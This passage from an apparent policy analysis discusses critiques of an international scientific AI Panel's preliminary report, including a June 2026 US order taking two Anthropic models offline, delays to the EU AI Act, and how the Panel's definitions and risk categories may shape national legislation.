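The Umeå researchers complain that the preliminary report undervalues existing law. Their complaint matters in practice because a government that wants to act on the Panel's findings soon will mostly have to use the laws it already has.

Their example, the American order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, shows the harm that improvising can do. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, but his officials acted against Anthropic later that month. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, now wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

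The example is weaker as evidence against the Panel. Officials issued the order against Anthropic before the report came out, so the report cannot have encouraged it. They also issued it under existing export-control law. The episode suggests that old statutes can be an imprecise tool for new problems, which is closer to the Panel's view than to its critics'.

The EU's AI Act, which the critics hold up as an example, is also less settled than they imply. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The Panel finds in its brief that the problem for governance is moving from AI models to AI agents, so legislators may have to revise rules they wrote with models in mind.

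In October, Tucker and colleagues complained that the brief neglects corporate liability. This complaint is harder to answer, because courts in most countries can already hold a company responsible for damage its products cause, without any international negotiation.

### Traces of the Panel's work so far

Speakers have begun to cite the Panel. In a United Nations transcript of the Geneva Dialogue, one speaker says the Panel concluded that steps to close the gap between countries exist but need sustained investment in countries' capacity to "shape, evaluate, and deploy AI". The speaker calls the source the Panel's "final report", although it is the preliminary report.

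The Panel's definition of AI may have a less visible but more important influence. Salvaggio worries that policies drawing on the Panel's report will adopt that definition. He has good reason to expect the wording to spread, since the EU's AI Act shares part of its definition with the OECD, which has no power to make law.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest precedent because, like the Panel's work, it is written by scientists and no government approves the text. According to the Brookings account, SB 53, California's law on public reporting by AI developers, draws partly on that report. Participants also said that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, a scientific assessment has influenced legislation in both China and California, while Washington was rejecting global governance. Oweke counts more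 than eighty countries working on AI strategies or laws, and many of their drafters will be looking for definitions and categories to copy.

By early December 2026, there was no clear example of a law, UN resolution or draft treaty based on the Panel's own findings, though one may exist in a country whose legislation few outsiders follow. The preliminary report was only five months old and the brief less than three, and most parliaments take longer than that to pass a bill.
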